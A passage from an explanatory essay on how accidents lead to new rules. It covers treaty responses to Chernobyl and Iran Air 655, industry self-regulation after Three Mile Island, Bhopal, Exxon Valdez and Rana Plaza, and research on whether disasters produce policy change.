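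Blaming the operators doesn't seem to have contributed much to this result. A government can promise to report a release of radiation whether an operator or a designer caused it. The treaty addressed the failing that was hardest to blame on the operators, the delay in warning other countries. The Soviet Union could accept it because no treaty had specifically required a warning in April, and because promising to make a telephone call was a small commitment. It ratified both conventions before the end of the year.

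The Soviet Union blamed the Chernobyl disaster on the plant's operators. That might have mattered more if governments had tried to write binding standards for reactor design, but it probably wasn't the reason they didn't. Western governments with large nuclear industries did not want international inspectors dictating their designs either.

### INSAG-7 changes the explanation

In 1992 INSAG published a revised account, INSAG-7, based partly on new Soviet investigations. It shifted most of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design and poor safety culture, meaning the attention an organisation and its staff give to safety.

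Two features of the design mattered most. In this type of reactor, cooling water also absorbed some of the neutrons that sustained the reaction. When the water boiled into steam, it absorbed fewer of them, so power rose, which boiled more water. The control rods had a related flaw, a graphite section on each rod below the part that absorbed neutrons. When operators lowered a fully withdrawn rod, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and the reaction there briefly sped up. Pressing the emergency shutdown button, which lowered all the rods together, could therefore cause a power surge.

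Engineers had seen the rod effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The designers told other plants about it and said they would make changes, but they had not made them by 1986. INSAG-7 also corrected some of INSAG-1's accusations. For instance, the rules had not forbidden running the reactor at such low power. The operators did break a rule by leaving too few rods in the core, but nobody had properly explained to them why that rule was vital to safety.

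INSAG still criticised the operators for continuing the test in conditions that nobody had planned or analysed, but it also found poor safety culture throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, ran and regulated reactors. States did not have to amend the two conventions after this reversal, because they had never written a cause of the accident into them.

### Wording that leaves the past alone

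International law makes it fairly easy to write a treaty that states can accept without admitting fault. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not bind a state for what it did before the treaty took effect, unless the parties intended otherwise. If the drafters say nothing about past events, the new duty covers only what happens after that date. They can also give every party the same duty, so that accepting it does not single out a culprit.

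The clearest example is the agreement on incidents at sea that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. Their warships had followed and harassed each other for years. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days, and each government blamed the other. The agreement required both navies to observe the existing rules for avoiding collisions, keep clear of each other's formations, and stop simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships. Officers from the two sides would meet every year to review it.

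The agreement does not describe the *Walker* collisions, so neither navy had to accept the other's version of them. Neither needed a convincing outside cause to blame. Both had lost control of a dangerous game and feared that another collision might start a battle. Because both sides made the same promises, each could regard the agreement as a restraint on the other. The Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances between ships, but the Americans refused, so captains still had to judge what was too close.

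The two countries signed another pact in 1989 on accidental clashes between their armed forces. It covered only unintentional acts, and officials said it was not aimed at incidents like flight 007, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*. Deliberately shooting at a misidentified target didn't count as an accident.

### Iran Air 655: payment without a new limit

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people on board the airliner. The American representative told ICAO's council that the captain had mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft that was descending towards him and ignoring repeated warnings. He also argued that the Iranian authorities should have kept the airliner away from the battle.

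ICAO's investigators found that the airliner had been climbing normally inside its assigned air corridor. American warships had sent it four warnings on the emergency frequency, but the crew might not have realised the warnings were meant for them. The ships had no equipment for listening to civil air traffic control.

The United States offered compensation *ex gratia*, as a voluntary payment rather than a legal debt. In a 1996 settlement that ended Iran's case at the International Court of Justice, it agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million, again without admitting liability.

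The council was milder than it had been with the Soviet Union. It "deplored" the use of weapons but did not condemn the United States. Iran's observer pointed out that council members, including the United States, had rejected mistake and self-defence as excuses in nearly all earlier cases. The United States held that incidents differ and deserve different responses. Augustin partly agreed, but concluded that politics had influenced ICAO's decisions perhaps more than the technical facts had.

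The council asked for safer air routes, better coordination between civil controllers and military forces, and a review of ICAO's technical standards. It also urged more states to ratify Article 3 bis. Nobody imposed a new limit on the American navy comparable to the 1984 ban. One reason is that the ban had already been written, and the *Vincennes* had failed to identify its target. But a stricter rule on when a warship may fire at an approaching aircraft would have constrained the navy far more than a telephone line constrained the Soviet Union, and the United States faced much less pressure to accept one. Blaming Iran may have reduced that pressure further.

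The United States submitted its own draft of the ban in 1984 and invoked Article 3 bis against Cuba in 1996, but the United States does not appear on ICAO's list of parties to the article.

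## How have industries accepted constraints after their own accidents?

A government can stay out of a treaty, but a company has to obey the laws of the countries where it operates. It can still lobby over how strict those laws are and agree with its competitors on rules of their own. Most of the companies that accept new rules after an industrial accident did not cause it, so they can truthfully give another company's accident as the reason, without admitting fault. The four cases below differ mainly in who could enforce the rules that followed.

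| Accident | Whom or what the companies blamed | Constraint that followed | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | The operators, the reactor's manufacturer, the regulator | Inspections by an industry institute | Other utilities and their insurer, with the federal regulator behind them |
| Bhopal, 1984 | A saboteur | A federal disclosure law and an industry code | For the law, a federal agency and citizens' lawsuits; for the code, only the trade association |
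| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | The ship's captain | The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 | The Coast Guard, other agencies and the courts |
| Rana Plaza, 2013 | The building's owner and local officials | A contract between clothing brands and trade unions | The unions, through arbitration |

### Three Mile Island and the utilities' inspectors

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from one of its two reactors. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Little radioactive material escaped, and most later studies found no clear effect on people's health. But the accident ruined the reactor and badly frightened the public.

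Babcock & Wilcox, which had made the reactor, blamed the operators' mistakes. The plant's owner, General Public Utilities, sued Babcock & Wilcox for failing to warn it. After a similar valve stuck in 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but it did not. The two companies settled during the trial in 1983. A presidential commission had already criticised both companies and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for neglecting the people who ran the equipment.

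The accident at Three Mile Island affected other utilities as well as General Public Utilities. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year, and other plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors had to shut temporarily for changes. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island did not restart until 1985. Utility managers had good reason to fear that another accident at any plant could close all of theirs.

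In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American company with a nuclear plant joined. INPO relies on peer review. Every two years or so, a team that includes experienced people from other utilities spends about two weeks at a plant, watches the crews at work and grades the plant against INPO's standards. INPO shares the grades privately with the industry's chief executives, so an executive who has neglected a plant has to face people whose own plants he has put at risk.

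Insurance adds a financial penalty. The utilities jointly own an insurer that pays for replacement electricity after an accident. It requires members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. A utility could also lose money through another's carelessness, because the federal Price-Anderson Act makes all reactor operators help compensate the public if a serious accident at one plant exhausts that plant's own insurance.

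The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO's standards are therefore firmer than a voluntary commitment, although no statute created them.

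The average American reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980 and less than once a year by the late 1990s. Over the same two decades, plants went from producing less than 60 percent of the electricity they were capable of to nearly 90 percent. Rees gives INPO much of the credit for these improvements in *Hostages of Each Other*, a book based on well over a hundred interviews. But the NRC had also tightened its rules on training, equipment and emergency planning, and competition in electricity markets later gave owners another reason to avoid shutdowns, so nobody can cleanly separate INPO's effect from the others.

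The record of nuclear oversight also has gaps. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a report from a watchdog group, accuses the NRC of leaving some high-priority safety problems unresolved for nearly twenty years. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, and years of INPO visits had not revealed the damage. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential so that people will speak frankly to its teams, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold its copies. The public therefore has to trust that someone is acting on the reports.

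Congress played a smaller part after the Three Mile Island accident. In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) attributes this to the accident's intangible effects and an already highly polarised debate over nuclear power. The utilities could set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) without first winning that debate.

### Bhopal and the sabotage theory

On the night of December 2, 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical, at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The reaction sent a cloud of gas over the city. The official death toll eventually exceeded 5,000, and other estimates are much higher. Hundreds of thousands of people were injured.

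The American company Union Carbide, which owned just over half of the Indian firm that ran the Bhopal plant, maintained that a disgruntled worker had deliberately connected a water hose to the tank. Consultants it had hired defended this theory in 1988. Critics thought the water had leaked in while workers were washing pipes. No court has tried anyone for sabotage. Either way, the plant's managers had switched off the refrigeration that should have slowed the reaction, and a tower for burning off escaping gas was out of service. Unlike the Tylenol poisoner, a saboteur at Bhopal could hardly have killed so many people without the company's neglect.

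In February 1989 Union Carbide agreed to pay $470 million to the Indian government, which had sued for more than $3 billion over the 1984 Bhopal gas leak. The settlement did not establish whether the company was at fault or require it to change how it ran its other plants. In 2010 an Indian court convicted seven former managers of Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary of negligence.

In the United States, a second leak made it harder to dismiss Bhopal as a foreign problem. In August 1985 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than a hundred people to hospital. The next year Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires companies to tell local emergency planners which hazardous chemicals they hold. Many manufacturers must also report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release every year. The Environmental Protection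 Agency publishes these figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. The agency can fine companies that do not report, and citizens can sue them.

The law requires companies to report their emissions but doesn't limit them, so a company can comply and go on polluting as before. Filing a report doesn't amount to admitting anything, since a company's competitors have to file too. But the reports gave outsiders figures they could use to check the industry's claims about itself.

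### Did Responsible Care work?

The industry itself responded in October 1989, when the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted a code called Responsible Care. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990, according to association figures cited by King and Lenox. The association's polls also showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies.

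Responsible Care was a condition of membership in the association. It had ten principles and more than a hundred management practices, covering areas such as accident prevention, waste and communication with neighbours. It set no targets. Companies had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but each decided by how much, and King and Lenox pointed out that using less office paper could count. Each company also assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for falling short.

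King and Lenox tested whether the code made a difference, using Toxics Release Inventory data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit in a given year. They treated a plant that emitted more than this as relatively dirty, and could track whether it became cleaner from year to year.

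The companies that joined Responsible Care polluted more, on average, for their size and type of business than those that stayed out. They also tended to be larger and better known. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, with faster cuts after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before Responsible Care existed.

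King and Lenox's results don't prove that the code made members worse. When they compared each company with itself over time, which removes any fixed differences between companies, the code no longer had a statistically significant effect. But that test could draw only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more completely, which would have made them look dirtier. The best-supported finding is that members did not improve faster, although that was one purpose of the code.

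King and Lenox suspected that some companies joined for protection. A company in trouble could point to its membership as a sign that it followed accepted practice, while outsiders found it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones. The industry's later figures are more favorable. 3E, which sells compliance services, repeats a claim that members of the association, since renamed the American Chemistry Council, are three times safer than other chemical companies. If careful companies are more likely to join, though, such a gap could exist even if the code didn't cause it. The association was also moving toward outside verification when King and Lenox wrote, so their results may not apply to later versions of the code.

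### Exxon Valdez and the captain

On March 24, 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The oil spread along more than 1,300 miles of shoreline and killed or injured an estimated 250,000 seabirds, according to E&E News (2019).

Much of the blame fell on the captain, Joseph Hazelwood, who had been drinking ashore and had left the third mate in charge on the bridge. Exxon soon dismissed Hazelwood. A jury later acquitted him of operating the ship while drunk but convicted him of negligently discharging oil, a misdemeanour. The National Transportation Safety Board also blamed his drinking, but added that the third mate was tired and overworked, that Exxon had failed to provide a fit captain and a rested crew, and that the Coast Guard had not tracked ships properly.

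The cleanup after the Exxon Valdez ran aground was slow and disorganised because nobody had enough equipment or people ready. A drunken captain could explain the grounding, but not this lack of preparation. In Hakai Magazine's *30 Years of OPA90*, a mariner who helped with the cleanup recalls realising that no one in the industry could respond effectively to a spill. The state's investigators looked well beyond the ship. Plater, who had chaired the legal task force of Alaska's oil spill commission, called the flaws systemic in *Learning From Disasters* (2011) and questioned whether anyone had corrected them by the time of the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010.

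Birkland credits public outrage over the spill with ending a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. A main dispute was whether federal law should override stricter state liability laws, as shipping and oil companies wanted. Superfund, the 1980 hazardous-waste law, already offered a model for the rest of the legislation. Eisner (2014) notes that it had borrowed its liability rules from earlier oil-spill law and added a fund that drew on a tax on the oil and chemical industries, but that Congress had not extended the new arrangements to oil spills.

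After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the Oil Pollution Act still took almost eighteen months to pass, although industry, environmental groups and Democrats in Congress all agreed that some law was necessary (Mulkern, 2010, *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?*). Further spills off Rhode Island, California and Texas kept the subject in the news. Kurtz (2004) argued in *Coastal Oil Pollution* that the popular account gives the *Exxon Valdez* too much credit, because a crisis combines with other short-term and long-term influences that may help or hinder a change in policy.

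Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a company that spills oil must pay for the cleanup, usually up to a limit, whether or not anyone proves it was careless. It must also have a plan for responding to a large spill. New tankers need double hulls, and owners had until 2015 to retire most single-hulled ones. States kept their power to impose stricter liability. Some provisions responded more directly to concerns about the captain of the Exxon Valdez by letting the Coast Guard check mariners' driving records for drink and drug offences.

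Oil companies could support the idea of a law while still blaming Hazelwood, because a second hull limits the oil that escapes whether the captain is drunk, tired or unlucky. Exxon did admit some fault in 1991, after the Act had passed, when the company and its shipping subsidiary pleaded guilty to environmental misdemeanours. The criminal charges cost Exxon $125 million, and it paid another $900 million to settle civil claims, E&E News reports.

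Large tanker spills have become much rarer. Worldwide, there were around 25 a year in the 1970s, about nine a year in the 1980s and about three a year in the 2000s, so the decline began long before the Act. International rules, better navigation and the fear of enormous cleanup bills all contributed, and it is uncertain how much of the decline is due to double hulls.

### Rana Plaza and the brands that owned no factories

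On April 24, 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Cracks had appeared the day before, but managers ordered workers back inside. The building's owner had added floors illegally, and officials had not stopped him. Foreign brands that bought clothes there could truthfully say that they neither owned the building nor employed the workers. Some at first denied buying from its factories.

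That defence was correct that the brands didn't own the factories, but it left out their influence over them. The brands chose the suppliers, set prices and deadlines, and often sent their own inspectors. Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network's *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013) says that company auditors had approved several factories where workers were later killed. It also says that, after a fire killed 21 workers at the Garib & Garib factory in 2010, some brands claimed to have spotted the danger and stopped ordering there. They had not told the authorities or other buyers.

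Campaigners and unions had a binding agreement ready before the Rana Plaza collapse. The agreement needed four large buyers to take effect. The American company PVH, which owns Calvin Klein, signed a version in March 2012, and the German retailer Tchibo followed in September. In November a fire at the Tazreen factory killed at least 112 people, but no other company signed. Walmart, Tesco and others instead proposed a looser programme with no binding way to resolve disputes. Rana Plaza collapsed five months after the fire. H&M, the largest buyer of Bangladeshi clothing, announced on May 13 it would sign, and nearly forty companies did the same within days.

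The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) does not mention Rana Plaza or say who was responsible for it. It required an independent inspector to examine the factories and publish the results. Each brand had to make its suppliers carry out the required repairs by a deadline and stop buying from those that refused. Each brand also had to negotiate prices that let suppliers afford the work, and pay up to $500,000 a year towards running the programme. A union that thought a brand was not complying could complain to a committee of brands and unions with a neutral chair, and then go to binding arbitration. A court in the brand's home country could enforce the arbitrators' decision.

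Walmart and Gap did not sign the agreement, as Alford (2013) noted in *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)*. Gap objected to how courts could enforce it, fearing American lawsuits. Both companies helped found a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no comparable power over them. Their refusal suggests that having someone else to blame was not enough to make a company sign, since they could blame the same building owner as the brands that did. Those brands were readier to accept the legal risk.

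Unions have used the arbitration clause in only two cases in thirteen years, both brought in 2016 and each against a brand whose name remains secret. They complained that the brands had not made suppliers finish repairs on time or ensured that the suppliers could afford them. In September 2017 the arbitrators ruled that they had authority to hear the claims, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). Both brands settled within five months and paid for repairs, when the hearing was a few months away. One agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for workers, according to The Financial Express' *Global apparel brand agrees to fix B'desh factory flaws* (2018). The arbitrators never decided whether either brand had broken the agreement.

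The Accord's office had to leave Bangladesh in 2020 after a long legal battle, The Daily Star reports, and a local body called the RMG Sustainability Council took over the inspections. Factory owners help run the council, which they did not do under the original Accord. The brands and unions signed a wider International Accord in 2021, renewed it in 2023, and extended the system to Pakistan.

By September 30, 2026, the Bangladesh programme covered 1,766 factories and 2.8 million workers, and inspectors had made 76,804 visits, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* (2026). Factories had corrected 81 percent of the hazards on average, but serious gaps remained. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) shows that by June inspectors had confirmed only a little over half of the required work on fire alarms and on sprinklers and similar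 systems. For boilers the figure was 13 percent, partly because regular follow-up inspections had begun only a year earlier. The original inspections left out boilers, and in 2017 a boiler explosion killed 13 people at Multifabs, a factory that the Accord covered.

It is harder to show that the legal obligation produced the repairs. The Alliance, with weaker obligations, had completed 90 percent of its repair plans when it closed in 2018, according to The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy*. Both programmes could threaten a factory with the loss of its customers, which may have mattered more to its owner than whether a union could sue those customers. The legal obligation matters more for what brands do once public attention fades, though a brand can still decline to renew. Hugo Boss and LPP left the Pakistan programme this year, according to FashionUnited's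 *Hugo Boss and LPP urged to rejoin Pakistan Accord on Rana Plaza* (2026). The Bangladesh agreement expires on December 31, 2026, and the parties are preparing to negotiate a new one, according to Textalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* (2026).

### Why a rule for everyone is easier to accept

Suppose ten companies can each spend $10 million on a safety measure. The measure saves the company that installs it $2 million in expected losses and saves each of the other nine $1 million, because an accident at one plant damages the whole industry. These numbers are invented, but nuclear power followed a similar pattern after 1979.

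| What the companies do | Benefit to one company | Its cost | Its net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It acts alone | $2 million | $10 million | Loses $8 million |
| All ten act | $11 million | $10 million | Gains $1 million |
| The other nine act and it does not | $9 million | $0 | Gains $9 million |

All companies would be better off if everybody acted, but none will act alone. A rule for the whole industry solves that problem, so companies may want one that they would never have followed by themselves. But each company does best if the others comply and it cheats. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) treats this free riding as a central difficulty, together with the risk that the worst companies will join to hide among the better ones. Somebody therefore has to check that members comply.

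A common rule also protects reputations because, like a treaty that gives every party the same duty, it singles nobody out. If only one company receives an order, people may ask what it did wrong. Even the company that had the accident can describe a common rule as the industry's new standard.

Exxon fought a clause in the Oil Pollution Act that singled it out, even though losing one route for one tanker was a small expense compared with the cost of double hulls. The clause barred any ship from Prince William Sound if it had spilled more than a million gallons of oil after March 22, 1989, two days before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. It did not name the ship, but everybody knew which one it meant. An Exxon subsidiary challenged the clause as a punishment without trial and lost in a federal appeals court in 2002.

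A common rule benefits some companies more than others. A large company can spread the cost of an inspection department over more sales than a small one, and it often has a well-known name to protect. King and Lenox found that larger and better-known chemical companies were more likely to join Responsible Care. Such companies may support a strict standard partly because smaller competitors will struggle to meet it.

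### When self-regulation keeps stricter law away

An industry may also regulate itself to make a law seem unnecessary. The Chemical Manufacturers Association was founded in 1872 to protect its members from harmful regulation, and King and Lenox thought it still had that aim more than a century later. They contrasted chemical companies with fishermen who agree to limit their catch. Overfishing directly reduces what fishermen can catch, but pollution hurts a chemical company mainly through its reputation. A trade association can protect that reputation by reducing pollution or by persuading people to worry less about it, and persuasion may be cheaper. Nash also observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or the government distrusts.

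The timing of Responsible Care fits a hope of preventing legislation. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes members of the chemical industry's association meeting to write their own response to chemical accidents around the time Congress was considering one. Congress still passed a law in 1990 that required many plants to write accident-prevention plans, but the new requirements had much in common with the industry's code. A code that does not prevent a law may still influence its content, and companies that already follow the code will find the law easier to accept.

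Other industries have also used voluntary measures in place of binding ones. Before Fukushima, Japan's utilities accepted voluntary protections against severe accidents but opposed compulsory ones. After the Tazreen fire, Walmart and Tesco supported a looser programme. Whatever its sponsors intended, it gave brands an alternative to the binding agreement already on offer.

INPO shows that an industry body need not weaken regulation. It hid its plant grades from the public, as a body protecting its members might, but the NRC could inspect the same plants and shut them. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs informed outsiders who can impose penalties, because companies are reluctant to punish one another and antitrust law may restrict how far they can. They compared only two programmes, and nuclear power had fewer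 companies and less competition than chemicals, so the NRC may not explain the whole difference between the programmes.

In Bangladesh, state inspectors were too weak to give the brands much reason to fear them. The Accord filled a gap in public enforcement more than it prevented a law, but it did so only in factories that supplied its signatories. The Financial Express counts another 800 to 1,000 factories, outside the two main owners' associations, that were never inspected by the Accord, the Alliance or the government's own programme.

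## How often do focusing events lead to new rules?

Most of the disasters described so far led to a binding rule, which is largely why people still write about them. Earlier fires at Garib & Garib and Tazreen also killed Bangladeshi garment workers, but writers now mention them mainly as background to Rana Plaza. Anyone who studies only the well-known cases will overestimate how often disasters change the law.

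Measuring how often accidents lead to laws requires counting all the accidents, including those that no law followed. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 50 serious industrial accidents in thirty years and passes ten safety laws, nine of them within a year after an accident, a different one each time. A historian who studied only the laws would find that 90 percent of them followed a recent accident, though only 18 percent of the accidents were followed by a law. Even 18 percent may exaggerate the accidents' influence, because with so many accidents some laws would follow one by coincidence.

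*Timescape of disaster risk governance in contemporary Japan* questions accounts that pair each disaster with a legal change. It draws on the historian Greg Bankoff's argument that a disaster begins long before the event that triggers it. Likewise, a law passed a month after a flood may have taken years of work. To find out what events contribute to legal change, researchers also have to study events after which nothing changed.

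### Birkland's four hazards

Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He examined testimony at congressional hearings to see which issues people raised and which groups took part. If an event focused attention on a new problem, witnesses should have discussed different subjects afterwards, and new groups should have testified if it mobilised people.

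Most of the events changed the dominant issues in their field, and some mobilised interest groups, but the politics differed greatly among the four hazards.

| Hazard | Who was organised | What the debate was mostly about |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | Scientists and engineers | Research and preparation |
| Hurricanes | Few people outside government | Relief and rebuilding |
| Oil spills | Environmental groups, opposed by oil and shipping companies | Prevention, cleanup and liability |
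| Nuclear accidents | Strong groups for and against nuclear power | Whether the technology was safe at all |

After a hurricane, members of Congress ask for money to help their constituents rebuild. Somebody also has to ask for stronger roofs, preferably with a proposal legislators can understand and pass. Scientists and engineers did this for earthquake safety, and Congress created a national earthquake programme in 1977. It did not create a comparable programme for windstorms until 2004. The earthquake programme mostly paid for research and planning, so its advocates had won attention and money but no binding rule for builders.

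Advocates can also try to contain an issue. After an oil spill, a shipping company may blame one captain's mistake, while an environmental group blames weak laws. At Three Mile Island, both sides were already organised, and the accident gave them more to argue about without bringing them closer to agreement.

Birkland's comparison makes a good case that organised advocates matter, but it can't separate their effect from other differences between the hazards. An oil spill, unlike a hurricane, has a company behind it that people can blame and sue. Congressional testimony is also a better measure of attention than of rules, and it doesn't cover state governments. Florida adopted a statewide building code after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, although hurricanes had few organised advocates in Washington.

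### Disasters in 85 countries

The broadest test, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), found no effect across 85 countries that had reported on their progress under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a voluntary international plan adopted in 2005 to reduce disaster risk. Governments rated themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 activities in areas such as early warning and public education.

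Nohrstedt and colleagues compared each country's average score for 2007 to 2011 with its average for 2011 to 2015, and checked whether countries that had suffered unusually many or unusually severe disasters in the first period improved more. To judge what was unusual, they used a database of 10,976 events between 1970 and 2011 and divided each country's recent number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses by its own long-term average. A flood that killed twenty people therefore counted for more in a country where floods rarely kill anyone.

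About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but their experience of disasters did not explain which ones did. The relationship between disasters and progress was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. It changed little when Nohrstedt and colleagues used averages over 10, 20, 30 or 40 years, or when they allowed for national income, types of hazard and starting scores.

Countries with similar losses sometimes reported very different results. Economic losses were 3.4 times the thirty-year average in Japan and 5.5 times in Chile, but Japan reported no change while Chile reported an improvement of 0.85 points, the second largest. The largest improvement was in Swaziland, where disasters had affected fewer people than usual.

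Japan's score of zero also shows that a general score for disaster policy can miss a major reform in one industry. The first period included the 2011 tsunami, and in 2012 Japan replaced its discredited nuclear regulator with a more independent one, which then wrote stricter safety rules. Officials also assigned the scores themselves. A government could raise its score by running a school programme, which places no binding constraint on anyone.

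Another reason the null result doesn't settle the question is that the database included droughts and epidemics, which often develop slowly, and the calculation combined several years of events. A single shocking flood might have had an effect that disappeared in the average. The study is strong evidence against the idea that worse disasters generally produce better policy, but weaker evidence about what happens after a sudden event with one obvious remedy.

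Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold (2024), in *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift*, reviewed Swiss flood regulation from 1848 to 2020 and looked for changes in its basic goals. Separately, they used hydrological records to identify major floods, including those that no such change followed. They concluded that a flood led to fundamental change only if it was large and an influential group already wanted change. Attention in the media and parliament mattered less.

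This supports Birkland's emphasis on organised groups, with the advantage that the hazard stays the same throughout. But fundamental policy changes are rare even over two centuries, so there were few to compare. Glaus and colleagues also looked for new goals and ideas, a higher standard than adopting one new safety rule.

### The same attention, opposite laws

American mass shootings provide a better test of cause and effect because they are sudden, their timing is close to random, and fifty state legislatures write gun laws. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) collected 20,409 gun bills and the 3,199 gun laws that states enacted between 1990 and 2014. They counted shootings that killed at least four people, at least three of whom were neither related to nor romantically involved with the killer, and excluded gang and drug violence. They compared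 the change in a state's legislation after a shooting with the change in other states over the same period, so that they would not mistake a national trend for an effect of the shooting.

A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced in the state by about 15 percent the following year, or 2.4 bills in an average state. Mass shootings accounted for only 0.13 percent of gun deaths, but by a rough estimate, each mass shooting death had as much effect on the number of bills as 125 ordinary gun homicides.

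What happened to the bills depended on which party controlled the legislature.

| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican-controlled legislature | Democratic-controlled legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | 48 percent more | 11 percent more, not statistically significant |
| Gun laws enacted | 32 percent more | 7 percent more, not statistically significant |
| Laws that loosened restrictions | 115 percent more | Fewer, not statistically significant |
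| Laws that tightened restrictions | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The legislators disagreed about what the shootings showed. Restricting sales makes sense if the problem is that a dangerous person could buy a rifle, while letting more people carry guns makes sense if the problem is that nobody at the scene could shoot back. The killer is to blame in both accounts. Florida adopted both remedies after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland in February 2018. Within weeks the Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21, and the following year it allowed classroom teachers to carry guns.

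The finding about stricter laws is less certain than the finding about looser ones. Luca and colleagues paid people to classify the laws from summaries, and these readers disagreed about 48 percent of them. After also excluding unclear and neutral laws, the researchers could use only 37 percent to measure the direction of change. Shootings that killed ten or more people did seem to produce stricter laws under both parties, but this result came from just 11 cases. The method also could not detect the effect of a shooting that changed laws nationwide, because it compared states with one another.

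The public did respond to mass shootings. In *Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans' engagement with gun policy*, Reny, Newman and colleagues (2023) examined daily records of internet searches, social media posts, petitions and political donations around shootings since 2011. Shootings with heavy news coverage caused large increases in most of these activities, while those with little coverage mostly did not. Supporters and opponents of gun control both searched and posted more, but petition signatures and donations increased only on the gun control side.

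People who acted after shootings mostly wanted stricter laws, but the laws that states passed became looser. The two studies cover mostly different years, which may explain part of the contrast. Gun-control groups were also much weaker in the earlier period, when together they had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association. A burst of donations does not immediately give a group lobbyists, draft bills and friendly committee chairs.

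That imbalance may have changed. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected future shootings to bring out better-informed advocates with specific policies to promote. But the magazine also reported that more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states had passed resolutions opposing the enforcement of new gun restrictions, so a state that passes a stricter law may still have trouble getting local officials to apply it.

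### Do crises bring reform?

Results like these have led some crisis researchers to doubt a belief that was once common in their field. Boin and 't Hart (2022), in *From crisis to reform*, call it the crisis-reform thesis: a crisis makes room for change by shaking people's confidence in existing arrangements and weakening those who defend them. Boin and 't Hart concluded that the research does not confirm this thesis. Crises are neither necessary nor sufficient for policy change, although they can prepare the way for it.

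A crisis also makes people want repairs. After a flood, residents want their houses back, and a government can satisfy many of them by restoring what was there before. The outcome depends heavily on how people interpret the event, as in the theory of crisis exploitation. But Boin and 't Hart admitted that it "remains a bit of an enigma" why some policymakers succeed in starting a reform while others fail.

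Their conclusion is consistent with the possibility that a disaster could make a new rule much more likely without guaranteeing one. Smoking, similarly, is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer, but it greatly increases the risk. Findings on how much more likely a disaster makes new rules vary. Luca and colleagues found a moderate increase in bills and a large increase in one kind of law, while Nohrstedt and colleagues found no improvement in general disaster policy.

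The Dutch political scientist Michiel de Vries expected a crisis to close more policy windows than it opens. His 2004 article "Framing Crises" examined how governments responded to explosions in fireworks factories. His expectation is plausible because attention is limited. A minister who spends six months on fireworks has less time for road safety. Proposals that don't fit the accepted explanation of the explosion may also be ignored.

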